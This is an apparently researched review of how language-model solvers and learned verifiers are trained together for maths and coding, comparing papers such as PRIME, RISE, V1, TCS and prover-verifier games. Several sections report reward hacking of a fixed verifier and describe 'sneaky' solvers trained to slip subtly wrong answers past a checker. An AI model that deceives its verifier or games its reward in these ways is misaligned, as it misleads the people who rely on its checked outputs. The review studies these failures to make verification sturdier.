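VerifyRM reads the reference answer whenever it scores a solution, and Math-Verify uses the same answer to check both members of every training pair. The choice of negative examples is odd for a method meant to keep up with the solver's mistakes, because they are altered copies of correct solutions, not wrong solutions that the solver wrote and VerifyRM overrated. The positive examples do follow the solver's changing style, but if the solver produces a strange kind of answer that VerifyRM scores highly, that answer never becomes a negative example. A rejection by Math-Verify is also weak evidence that an altered answer is wrong, so the quality of the negative examples depends mostly on the assistant.

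Hong and colleagues trained two small solvers on 10,000 problems and averaged their accuracy over five maths benchmarks. Training with the updated verifier raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from about 55% to 58.0% and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 38.5% to 42.7%. Training with the rule-based Math-Verify as the only reward gave 57.5% and 42.2%, so the updated verifier added only half a point for each model.

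### A score for every token

Cui and colleagues call their method PRIME. Its verifier scores every token of a solution without writing a critique. The verifier is an ordinary language model, and the method compares it with a frozen reference model. The reward for a token is

r = β log(p_verifier / p_reference),

where the two values of p are the probabilities that the models assign to the token, given the text before it, and β is 0.05. Suppose the reference model gives the word "cancel" a probability of 0.20 at some point in a solution. If the verifier gives it 0.05, the reward is −0.07, and if the verifier gives it 0.40, the reward is +0.03.

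The sum of these rewards is the score for the whole solution, and the verifier trains only on this total. A sigmoid turns the total into a probability that the solution is correct, and the loss compares that probability with a label of 1 or 0 from the answer key, as for any outcome reward model. To lower a wrong solution's score, training has to make the verifier less likely than the reference model to write it, which means lowering the probability of particular tokens. Wording that appears mostly in wrong solutions should lose the most probability. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which developed this way of scoring steps, found that additional training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels gave no improvement.

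PRIME's token rewards for a partly written solution add up to β log E[exp(R/β)], where R is the total score of the finished solution and E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish it. This sum is a forecast of the final score that gives more weight to higher-scoring endings, and each token's reward is the change it makes to the forecast. Like *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, the scores therefore measure value rather than correctness, but PRIME doesn't have to sample the endings.

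However, the forecast can be wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that the verifier learns to predict the correctness of complete solutions but then scores unfinished ones. The formula doesn't remove this problem, because it averages over every possible ending and the verifier has trained on only a few. Training against the answer key therefore corrects the total score directly, but not how the verifier divides that total among the tokens.

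In each round of training, PRIME has the solver write four solutions to each of 256 problems and marks them against the answer key. It then drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current solver. The verifier assigns a reward to each token in the remaining solutions, then trains on the answer key's marks. The solver then trains on the sum of two advantages for each token, one based on the marks and the other on the verifier's rewards for that token and those after it. Both advantages use the other solutions to the same problem as a baseline.

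The solver, verifier and reference model all start with the same weights, so every token reward is zero at first. The verifier is trained only on the current solver's outputs and needs no labels beyond those already collected for the solver's reward.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on written solutions and then trained it with PRIME on a collection of 457,000 maths and 27,000 coding problems. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the answer key alone. Further training to 592 steps raised the average to 43.9%. Each step took 28% longer than without the verifier, but PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time. The gain was smaller with the GRPO algorithm, where average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 37.8%.

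Making the verifier larger didn't help. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, verifiers with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave average maths scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

*RL Tango* criticises PRIME because its verifier always gives the same text the same score, which may make it easier to exploit than a verifier that samples a fresh critique each time. Sampling seems a limited defence because a verifier that accepts a bad step four times out of five still rewards it on average. In *RL Tango*'s own comparison, its solver averaged 49.5% on five maths benchmarks, while a solver trained with PRIME averaged 44.8%. Both used the same base model and training data, but *RL Tango*'s verifier also reasons in text and learns by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether sampling caused the gap.

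*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) states that PRIME works only for tasks with a binary outcome. This seems too strict, because Cui and colleagues rewarded programs by the fraction of unit tests they passed. But the loss does need a label between 0 and 1.

### Learning from reference reasoning

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides the solver's reasoning into slices of at most about 320 tokens. The verifier, called a discriminator, marks each slice 1 if it seems sound and 0 if not. The solver's reward is the average mark, plus 1 if the final answer matches the answer key.

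The verifier's own reward is R_d + 0.5 R_a. The second term, R_a, measures how often its marks agree with the correctness of the final answer. The first term is

R_d = E_ref[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))],

where D(x) is the verifier's estimate of the probability that slice x came from a reference solution. The two averages are over reference slices and the solver's slices. If D is 0.8 for a reference slice and 0.3 for a solver's slice, R_d is log 0.8 + log 0.7, or about −0.58. A verifier that can't tell them apart and gives 0.5 to both gets −1.39.

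Only R_a ties the verifier to the answer key, and it does so crudely. If a solution has nine sound slices and one with a fatal error, R_a favours marking all ten slices 0. R_d rewards the verifier for recognising where a slice came from, even if the solver's slice is sound. R_d therefore pulls the solver towards the reference style of reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is better than the solver's own.

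The main solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from the same family. Before joint training, the verifier learned the task from examples labelled by a larger model. Joint training raised the solver's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.0% to 61.3%, averaged over 30 attempts per problem, while reinforcement learning from the answer key alone raised it to 56.3%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, with a verifier of the same size, improved from 43.7% to 53.7%. Joint training of the Qwen solver took 19 hours, compared with 16 for training on the answer key alone. Liu, Ye and colleagues kept the time this low by limiting each verifier response to 128 tokens. Without the limit, training took 43 hours and accuracy was about the same.

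The team also tried a version without the final-answer reward. The solver stopped after three slices and trained only on the verifier's marks. This version reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 in 6 hours.

### The same verifier, held fixed

Beating a solver trained on the answer key alone shows only that a verifier can help. Testing whether the verifier needs updating requires a comparison with the same verifier held fixed. All four papers include this comparison, but *RL Tango* and Cui and colleagues show the results only as curves. The table gives percentage accuracy for the other two.

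| Solver and test | No learned verifier | Verifier fixed | Verifier updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, five benchmarks | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Hong and colleagues: Llama-3.2-1B, five benchmarks | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |
| Liu, Ye and colleagues: Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| Liu, Ye and colleagues: Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.3 |

(The 29.2 is the average of the five scores that Hong and colleagues report. Their paper prints 38.91 instead, which doesn't match those scores.)

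When Hong and colleagues kept VerifyRM fixed, both solvers ended up far worse than before training. The Qwen solver's accuracy on MATH problems collapsed at around step 120 while its reward climbed to almost 1. This reward hacking happened even though VerifyRM could see the reference answer. When they updated VerifyRM alongside the solver, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout joint training, barely above the fixed version's 89.4%, yet the two verifiers had opposite effects on the solver. This is good evidence that the benefit came from updating the verifier during training rather than from using a generally more accurate one.

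The size of the collapse probably depends on how the solver is rewarded. In *Cooper*, a solver that fools VerifyRM can get full reward for a wrong answer. The main versions of the other three methods also reward the solver directly from the answer key, so the solver gains less by fooling the verifier. *Cooper*'s result is therefore strong evidence against using a fixed verifier as the only reward for correctness, but much weaker evidence about using one to supplement an answer key.

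Cui and colleagues tested a fixed verifier in that supplementary role. They trained a verifier in advance on about 500,000 solutions from other models, then compared keeping it fixed during PRIME with updating it. The fixed verifier separated the solver's correct and incorrect solutions well at first, but became steadily worse as the solver changed. The updated one improved, and its solver scored higher on the benchmarks. Solver accuracy was highest with a third verifier, which had no advance training and learned only from the solver's own solutions during the run. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the verifier started from the same model as the solver and never had to adjust to a different kind of solution.

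In Liu, Ye and colleagues' experiment, the fixed verifier gave nearly half of the gain over the answer key on AIME 2024. Part of the remaining gain may have come from the reference solutions rather than from the verifier keeping up with the solver. Updating the verifier with only R_a raised accuracy by 0.8 points over the fixed verifier on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Updating it with only R_d, which brings in the reference solutions, raised accuracy by 1.6 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on AIME 2025.

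*RL Tango*'s comparison is the least informative of the four. It used two 1.5-billion-parameter models on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a list. With the verifier fixed, the solver made no progress for the first 20 steps. It improved as α reduced the verifier's influence, but still finished below a solver trained with no verifier. The fixed verifier seems to have had little training beyond learning the format, so its judgements were poor from the start. The experiment shows that a bad verifier can hold a solver back, but not that a good one becomes outdated.

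A better test would be to freeze the verifier from the end of joint training and use it to train a new solver from the original starting point. If the new solver did as well as the jointly trained one, the benefit would come from having a well-trained verifier, and there would be no need to keep updating it. The main experiments in these papers don't include this test.

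## The case for one model that both solves and verifies

A verifier can reject the "changes cancel" solution only if it has learned that the second percentage applies to the new price. A solver needs the same fact to reach $75. If solving and checking rely mostly on the same knowledge, a second model has to relearn it, while a single set of weights could do both tasks.

According to *S²R* (2025), which trains models to verify and correct their own work, existing models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. This suggests that solving and verifying are overlapping skills, but solving a problem again can repeat the original mistake. *S²R* therefore also tried prompting models to check an answer without solving the problem again.

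But being good at solving problems doesn't make a model good at judging its own solutions. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers in which models trained with RLVR judged their own wrong solutions to be correct. The case for a single model is therefore that it already has most of the knowledge needed to check solutions and needs practice in using it.

Using one model also has practical advantages. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Putting the Value Back in RL* that a separate verifier takes up memory, which can limit the size of the solver. With one model, the solutions sampled to train the solver can also train the verifier, so the verifier always learns from the solver's current outputs. After training, anyone who has the solver also has a verifier for it. PPO's value network can also rank finished solutions, but GRPO and related methods don't have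 one.

### The common recipe

Most methods of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each training problem.
2. The answer key labels each solution correct or incorrect.
3. A template combines a problem and a solution into a new prompt that asks whether the solution is correct.
4. The same model answers this prompt, and training rewards it if the verdict matches the label.
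5. The model's weights are updated using both the solutions and the verdicts.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) argues that practice at checking answers also makes a model better at solving problems. It describes the checking task as ordinary RLVR with a different question and reference answer.

In this recipe, the verdict doesn't affect the solver's reward. The "changes cancel" solution earns 0 because its answer is wrong, whether or not the model approves it. The verdict earns its own reward, 1 for rejecting the solution and 0 for approving it. Getting a wrong solution approved therefore doesn't raise the solver's reward, which rules out the kind of reward hacking that Hong and colleagues saw with a fixed verifier. But the two tasks can still interfere, because every update for one changes the weights that the other uses.

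Checking also adds to the computation needed for training. Pan and colleagues calculate that N problems with k solutions each and m verdicts per solution require N × k × (1 + m) responses, compared with N × k without verdicts. With 1,000 problems, 8 solutions each and one verdict per solution, the total doubles from 8,000 to 16,000.

*FABSVer* reduces this cost by having the model write a solution and a verdict in one response. It is an exception to the usual recipe because the verdict's accuracy does affect the reward for the whole response, including the solution:

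| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

The model gets no reward for approving a solution unless that verdict agrees with the answer key. But the reward still favours approval when the model is unsure. If a solution has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is q for approving it and 0.25 + 0.25q for rejecting it, so approval is the better choice whenever q is above one third.

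The shared reward can also discourage correct solutions. Suppose four responses all have the right answer, but one ends with the wrong verdict. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and GRPO's normalisation gives the last response an advantage of −1.73. Training would then make both its correct reasoning and its wrong verdict less likely. In return, Pan and colleagues report that *FABSVer* takes 51% to 71% of the training time of existing methods.

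### Written critiques and one-word verdicts

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RISE, which uses reinforcement learning with PPO to train one model to both solve problems and check solutions. A solution scores 1 if the right answer is in the required box, −0.5 if the boxed answer is wrong, and −1 if there is no box. To check a solution, the model receives a prompt containing these rules, writes a critique and then predicts the score. The critique's reward depends on whether the predicted score exactly matches the real one.

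In each round of RISE, the model writes 8 solutions to each of 1,024 problems. RISE then selects 128 of these solutions, and the model writes 8 critiques of each. This adds 1,024 critiques to the 8,192 solutions, far fewer than if the model had to judge every solution.

RL^V, the method of Sareen and colleagues, has no written critique. It adds the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." after a solution and trains the model to give the right word a high probability. The full training objective is

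J = J_RL + λ J_verify,

where J_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective for the solver, J_verify is the average log-probability of the right word, and λ sets the weight of the checking task. Each batch contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, with the rarer kind repeated as needed.

RISE's loss can improve the reasoning that leads to a verdict, but only by trial and error, because the model is given no examples of good critiques. RL^V's loss trains the model on the correct verdict for every solution, but the model has to give that verdict without writing out any reasoning. Checking with RL^V also takes much less compute, because each verdict is only one word.

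The two methods also use verdicts differently after training. RISE weights votes among solutions by its predicted scores. With four solutions per problem, this beat ordinary majority voting by 0.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. RL^V takes the probability of "Yes" as a score, which can weight votes or choose the best of n solutions. Sareen and colleagues also used this score to decide how long the model should reason. The model started with a limit of 1,024 tokens and, if the winning answer's score was too low, tried again with 2,048 and then 4,096. Neither method uses the verdict in the solver's reward.

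Liu, Liang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 competition problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The last column shows how accurate the RISE model's verdicts would be if it rejected every solution. (The true figures are slightly lower if some solutions had no boxed answer, because those need a different score.)

| Model size | Solving: answer key only | Solving: RISE | Verdicts: answer key only | Verdicts: RISE | Rejecting everything |
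|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Without practice in checking, each model's verdicts were about as accurate as the share of problems it solved, as we would expect from a model that approves nearly everything it writes. RISE clearly changed this, but the large gains in verdict accuracy overstate how well the models learned to check. The smallest model did no better than rejecting every solution would have. On AIME 2024, it solved 2.9% of problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly, while constant rejection could have reached about 97%. The two larger models beat constant rejection by about 8 and 12 points, which is better evidence of checking skill.

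Liu, Liang and colleagues also tested whether the verifier needs the solver's current outputs. They replaced the fresh solutions in the checking prompts with solutions from a finished model that had trained only on the answer key. Solving accuracy stayed about the same, but verdict accuracy fell considerably. This fits earlier evidence that a verifier benefits from training on the solutions it will judge.

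Sareen and colleagues tested RL^V mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On the 500 MATH problems, with 512 solutions per problem, the model trained with RL^V was 4 points more accurate than one trained with the same reinforcement learning but without practice at checking solutions. On graduate-level physics questions, which were not in its training, the gain was more than 10 points. The baseline model also scored its own solutions, using the same verification question, so these gains came from the training rather than from having a verifier.

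The effect of the weight λ depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With GRPO, increasing λ raised verdict accuracy from about 50% to 80% on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average of the others in its group, verdict accuracy rose by a similar amount and solving accuracy was highest at a λ of about 1. One model can therefore learn both tasks, but learning to verify can sharply reduce solving accuracy even when the verdict never enters the solver's reward.

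Sareen and colleagues also trained a separate verifier on solutions saved from the same run, and it was about as accurate as the shared one. This supports the practical case for RL^V, since the shared verifier needs no extra model and loses little accuracy. But if learning to solve greatly helped a model learn to check, we would expect the shared verifier to do better. The comparison also doesn't show whether the shared verifier is more likely to approve the solver's most typical mistakes, because two verifiers with similar overall accuracy can make different errors.

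### Comparing two solutions at a time

RISE and RL^V judge each solution separately. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V₁* that models scoring their own work this way often give high marks to nearly everything. On one programming problem, only 4 of 16 candidate programs were correct, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of them the maximum score of 10 and chose one that was too slow on large inputs. When it compared two programs at a time, it distinguished the slow method from a faster one and chose a correct program.

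Comparing every pair would take a lot of compute, since 16 solutions make 120 pairs. V₁-Infer, the selection method in *V₁*, instead compares every solution with at least two others, then uses the remaining comparisons on solutions with similar results so far. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and a larger gap makes the result count for more. A 9 against a 3 has a weight of 0.67, while a 6 against a 5 has a weight of 0.11. V₁-Infer then chooses the solution with the highest weighted share of wins.

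With a total of 64 model calls for writing and checking solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks when it compared solutions in pairs and 33% when it scored them separately. But comparing solutions can also introduce errors. In one software repair task, the model chose a complicated patch that looked more thorough but broke something else, while with separate scoring it chose a simple patch that worked.

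V₁-PairRL, the training method that Singh and colleagues published in March 2026, teaches a model to make these comparisons. As in RISE and RL^V, the verdict doesn't enter the solver's reward. A program earns 1 if it passes all the tests in the training data and 0 otherwise. The verifier's reward for a pair is the average of two scores, one for each program:

score = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

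where v is the model's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. If the model rates a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.3, the scores are 0.9 and 0, so the reward is 0.45.

The model reads two programs together, but this reward depends only on how closely each rating matches that program's own label, so the second program only provides context. The cut-off at 0.2 also discourages the model from expressing uncertainty. If a program has a 60% chance of being correct, a rating of 1 earns 0.6 on average, a rating of 0 earns 0.4, and a rating of 0.6 earns nothing. The best rating is always 0 or 1. This makes the reward poorly suited to V₁-Infer, which treats the gap between two ratings as a measure of confidence. Singh and colleagues added the cut-off because the verifier otherwise learned to give everything a middling score. They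 also trained only on pairs with at least one correct program, because without this restriction the solver could drift towards empty programs that were easy to judge.

To keep the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning fair, Singh and colleagues allowed each method 8 responses per problem. The baseline used all 8 to write programs, while V₁-PairRL used 4 to write programs and 4 to compare them, each time with a different pair. V₁-PairRL gave its two objectives equal weight, and training ran for 150 steps on a set of 24,000 programming problems.

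The trained model, a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then wrote 16 programs per problem and made 32 comparisons. It reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of recent programming problems, while a model trained to score programs separately and choose by those scores reached 47.4%. The gap was 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 on CodeContests. The models differed both in their training and in how they chose an answer, so these gaps combine the two effects. When the baseline without checking practice also used V₁-Infer, V₁-PairRL's lead on one of the LiveCodeBench sets was 3.6 points. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing solutions, which doesn't require joint training.

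Singh and colleagues also repeated joint training with programs that the original model had written before the run. This version did worse on all three benchmarks than the one that compared its own current programs. RISE also did better with fresh checking problems.

The maths results in *V₁* concern only the selection method. On HMMT, a competition for secondary-school students, paired comparisons beat separate scores by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Neither model was trained with V₁-PairRL, which Singh and colleagues tested only on programming, so it is unclear whether joint training on pairs would help with maths.

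### Writing tests instead of verdicts

In programming, a verifier can write a test, which is more useful than an opinion. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. Acting as the verifier, the model reads a problem and a candidate program, then writes an input and the output that a correct program should give. A computer runs the candidate program on that input and compares its output with the expected one.

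Suppose the task is to calculate a jacket's price after a percentage rise and a percentage cut. A faulty program subtracts one percentage from the other and applies the difference once. On a price of 80 with no rise and a 25% cut, it correctly returns 60, so this test misses the error. With a 25% rise and a 25% cut, it returns 80 instead of 75, and a test with 75 as the expected output catches the error. But a model that makes the same mistake when writing the test might give 80 as the expected output, in which case the faulty program would pass and a correct one would fail.

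The method, called Test Cases Scaling or TCS, guards against such bad tests during training by running a reference program that is known to be correct. It trains the verifier in two stages:

1. A test earns 1 if the reference program gives the expected output. The test must also differ from the examples in the problem description.
2. A test earns 1 only if it meets those conditions and the faulty program it targets fails, whether by giving a wrong output, crashing or running out of time.

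The model can earn rewards with trivial tests in the first stage. But when training started with the second stage, the model earned almost no reward for many steps because it rarely wrote a test that met all the conditions. Xu and colleagues therefore started with the first stage and switched to the second once about 75% of the tests were valid. This took 200 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

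TCS takes the candidate programs for its test-writing prompts from the solver's recent outputs and discards older ones as training continues. In the second stage, it keeps only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests, so the verifier trains on the solver's current mistakes.

The solver's reward depends only on the tests in the dataset, not on the tests the model generates. If generated tests counted, the model could increase its solver reward by writing tests that its own faulty programs would pass. The model also gets no verifier reward for a weak or invalid test.

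After training, the model writes several programs and one test for each. The computer runs every program on all the tests and selects the program that passes the most. No reference program is available at this point, so a test with a wrong expected output can still lead to a bad choice.

Xu and colleagues give a bound on how often this happens. Let α be the probability that a test has a wrong expected output. Let δ be the probability that a test is valid and exposes a given faulty program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. With N programs and K independent tests, and at least one correct program, the chance of choosing a faulty one is at most

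(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2),

provided that δ is greater than α. For 16 programs with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, 64 tests give a bound of about 9%. With only 16 tests, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The main experiments used one test per program, so the case for TCS rests mostly on the measured results.

These experiments also separated the effects of training on each job. The table shows percentage accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on TACO, a set of programming problems, and on LiveCodeBench. "First attempt" is the average accuracy of a single program, and "selected" is the accuracy when the model's own tests are used to choose among 16 programs on TACO or 32 on LiveCodeBench.

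| Training | TACO: first attempt | TACO: selected | LiveCodeBench: first attempt | LiveCodeBench: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Programs only | 11.2 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Tests only | 7.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Both (TCS) | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

Training the model to write programs did very little to improve its ability to test them. On TACO, selection added less than a point after training on programs alone, but more than 7 points after training on tests alone. This counts against the view that a model learns to check solutions by learning to produce them, although both skills could still draw on the same knowledge.

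The jointly trained model had the best results in every column, but this doesn't show that the two roles need to share weights. Xu and colleagues also selected among TCS's programs using tests from the model trained only to write tests. This gave 18.8% on TACO and 25.9% on LiveCodeBench, within 2 points of TCS using its own tests. The remaining gap may come from shared weights, or from TCS having trained on the mistakes of a stronger solver. Training a separate test writer on TCS's faulty programs would help distinguish these explanations.

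The larger model showed similar gains. Using its own tests to choose among its programs raised accuracy from 24.1% to 35.4% on TACO and from 37.0% to 48.8% on LiveCodeBench. A separate general-purpose reward model, choosing from the same programs, reached 31.1% and 43.0%. Adding the public tests that come with each problem raised the larger model's accuracy to 39.4% and 54.8%. On TACO, also with the public tests, training for the same number of steps with only the first stage's reward gave 36.7%, so learning to target particular faults added 2.7 points.

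## The case for training solver and verifier as opponents

In most of the designs described so far, the solver tries to be right, and the verifier learns from the mistakes the solver happens to make. Those mistakes are only a small sample of the wrong solutions a verifier might accept. A verifier that has seen the "changes cancel" argument many times may reject it and still accept a subtler error that the solver has never made. Some researchers therefore argue that a verifier becomes trustworthy only by facing solutions written to fool it. (The Generative Adversarial Reasoner also gives its two models opposed rewards, but it never asks the solver to be wrong.)

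### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, described a game with two players. The verifier is weak but trusted, and has to answer a yes-or-no question. The solver, which they call a prover, is stronger but untrusted, and sends the verifier one message about the question. Each player minimises a loss:

verifier's loss = −log p(true answer)

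solver's loss = −log p(yes)

Here p is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer after reading the message. The verifier is trained to be right, and the solver is trained to get a "yes", whether or not that is the true answer. The players therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The solver learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no plus, the solver sent the coordinates of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative solver were easy to deceive.

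Anil and colleagues wanted an outcome in which no solver can trick the verifier into a false "yes" (soundness) and some solver can always convince it of a true one (completeness). Whether the game leads there depends on the order of moves, where a move means settling on a strategy:

- If the verifier sees the question before it moves, its best strategy is to give the right answer whatever the message, so it never learns to check anything.
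- If the solver moves first and the question comes last, the solver's best strategy is to send nothing useful. Suppose half the true answers are yes. With uninformative messages, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the solver's average loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, the solver's loss rises to 1.20.
- If both players move at once and then see the question, a sound and complete verifier is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. But a verifier that ignores every message is also an equilibrium.
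- If the verifier moves first and sees the question afterwards, every equilibrium is sound and complete.

The game therefore works best when the verifier commits to a way of checking before the solver looks for the best way to beat it. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) later used such games to study how a weak verifier can solve tasks beyond its abilities with help from a solver it can't trust.

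### Helpful and sneaky solvers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the verifier-first game to grade-school maths. The verifier scores whole written solutions, and one large model plays two solvers under different prompts. The helpful solver must write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the sneaky solver must get incorrect ones accepted. The sneaky solver is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the solver's pretraining compute.

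The problems came from GSM8K and 100,000 synthetic additions, all with known answers. Half were for training the verifier and half for training the solvers. Each round had three stages:

1. The verifier started again from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data mixed solutions from the original solver and from the solvers of every earlier round, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
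2. The solver also started again from its original weights. It trained with PPO against the new verifier, which stayed fixed, and played each role half the time.
3. The round ended when the sneaky solver's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful solver's correct ones. Solutions from this round then joined the verifier's data for the next.

Each round of verifier training includes the solver's successful tricks from the previous round, and the older solutions in the mixture should stop the verifier from forgetting earlier tricks.

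The solver's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role, or as a penalty if it doesn't. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
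|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the unconvincing correct solution earns less than the fairly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to prioritise convincing the verifier. They also tried a simpler rule, under which a solution earned the verifier's score if it fitted its role and −2 otherwise. It worked worse, apparently because the helpful and sneaky solvers soon wrote in different styles, so the verifier could separate correct from incorrect solutions by style without learning to find errors. With the main rule, a small classifier could tell the two solvers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance in the last round.

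### Harder to fool, easier to read

The sneaky solver needed more training each round to fool the verifier. This might only be because it shared weights with the helpful solver, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky solvers to attack the verifier from each round. They used three reward rules, including one that rewarded only a high score from the verifier. These attacks also took longer against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the solver's size, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

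The method worked only within a range of verifier sizes. A verifier one ten-thousandth of the solver's size made training unstable. A verifier as large as the solver didn't become more robust, and the resulting solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned these runs carefully, but they suspect that a sneaky solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, this kind of game would work poorly with a single model in both roles.

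The solver may not need to be told to give wrong answers to serve as an opponent. In another version, it had no assigned role and was trained only to raise the score the verifier gave it, until its accuracy fell below 20%. Its solutions were then added to the verifier's next training set. Over the rounds, the solver's accuracy generally took longer to fall that far, but the verifiers did not always get better at resisting the helpful-and-sneaky attacks. This suggests that a verifier can learn a good deal from ordinary reward hacking, but that deliberate deception exposes some further weaknesses.

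In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether text that a small model can check is easier for people to check. They gave 75 hired checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. When the solver had trained on the answer key alone, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became hard to understand. The checkers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained solver. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful solver's solutions improved over the rounds and ended close to their levels for the original model, even though the solver now got more problems right.

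The result is striking because the training used no human judgement. But a strict time limit penalises long solutions as well as unclear ones, so some of the difference may be due to length. The test also left out problems on which a solver's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round.

The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot is weaker. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky solver wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied correctly but calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5, which gave 75 for her father. The checkers' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the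 trend.

### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful solver was less accurate than the solver trained on the answer key alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the helpful solver improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of roughly 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the other.

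One likely cause is that the same text is used both to find the answer and to explain it. A solver may need to try several approaches, backtrack and recheck to find an answer, which makes the solution harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and a second write it up for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system two years later.

One approach first trains a solver for correctness and then leaves it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the solver's work and rewrites it. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier when that answer is right. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier trains on both kinds of text, so the game still needs an answer key. But since the solver isn't trained during the game, the game can't make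 it less accurate.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school test problems.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

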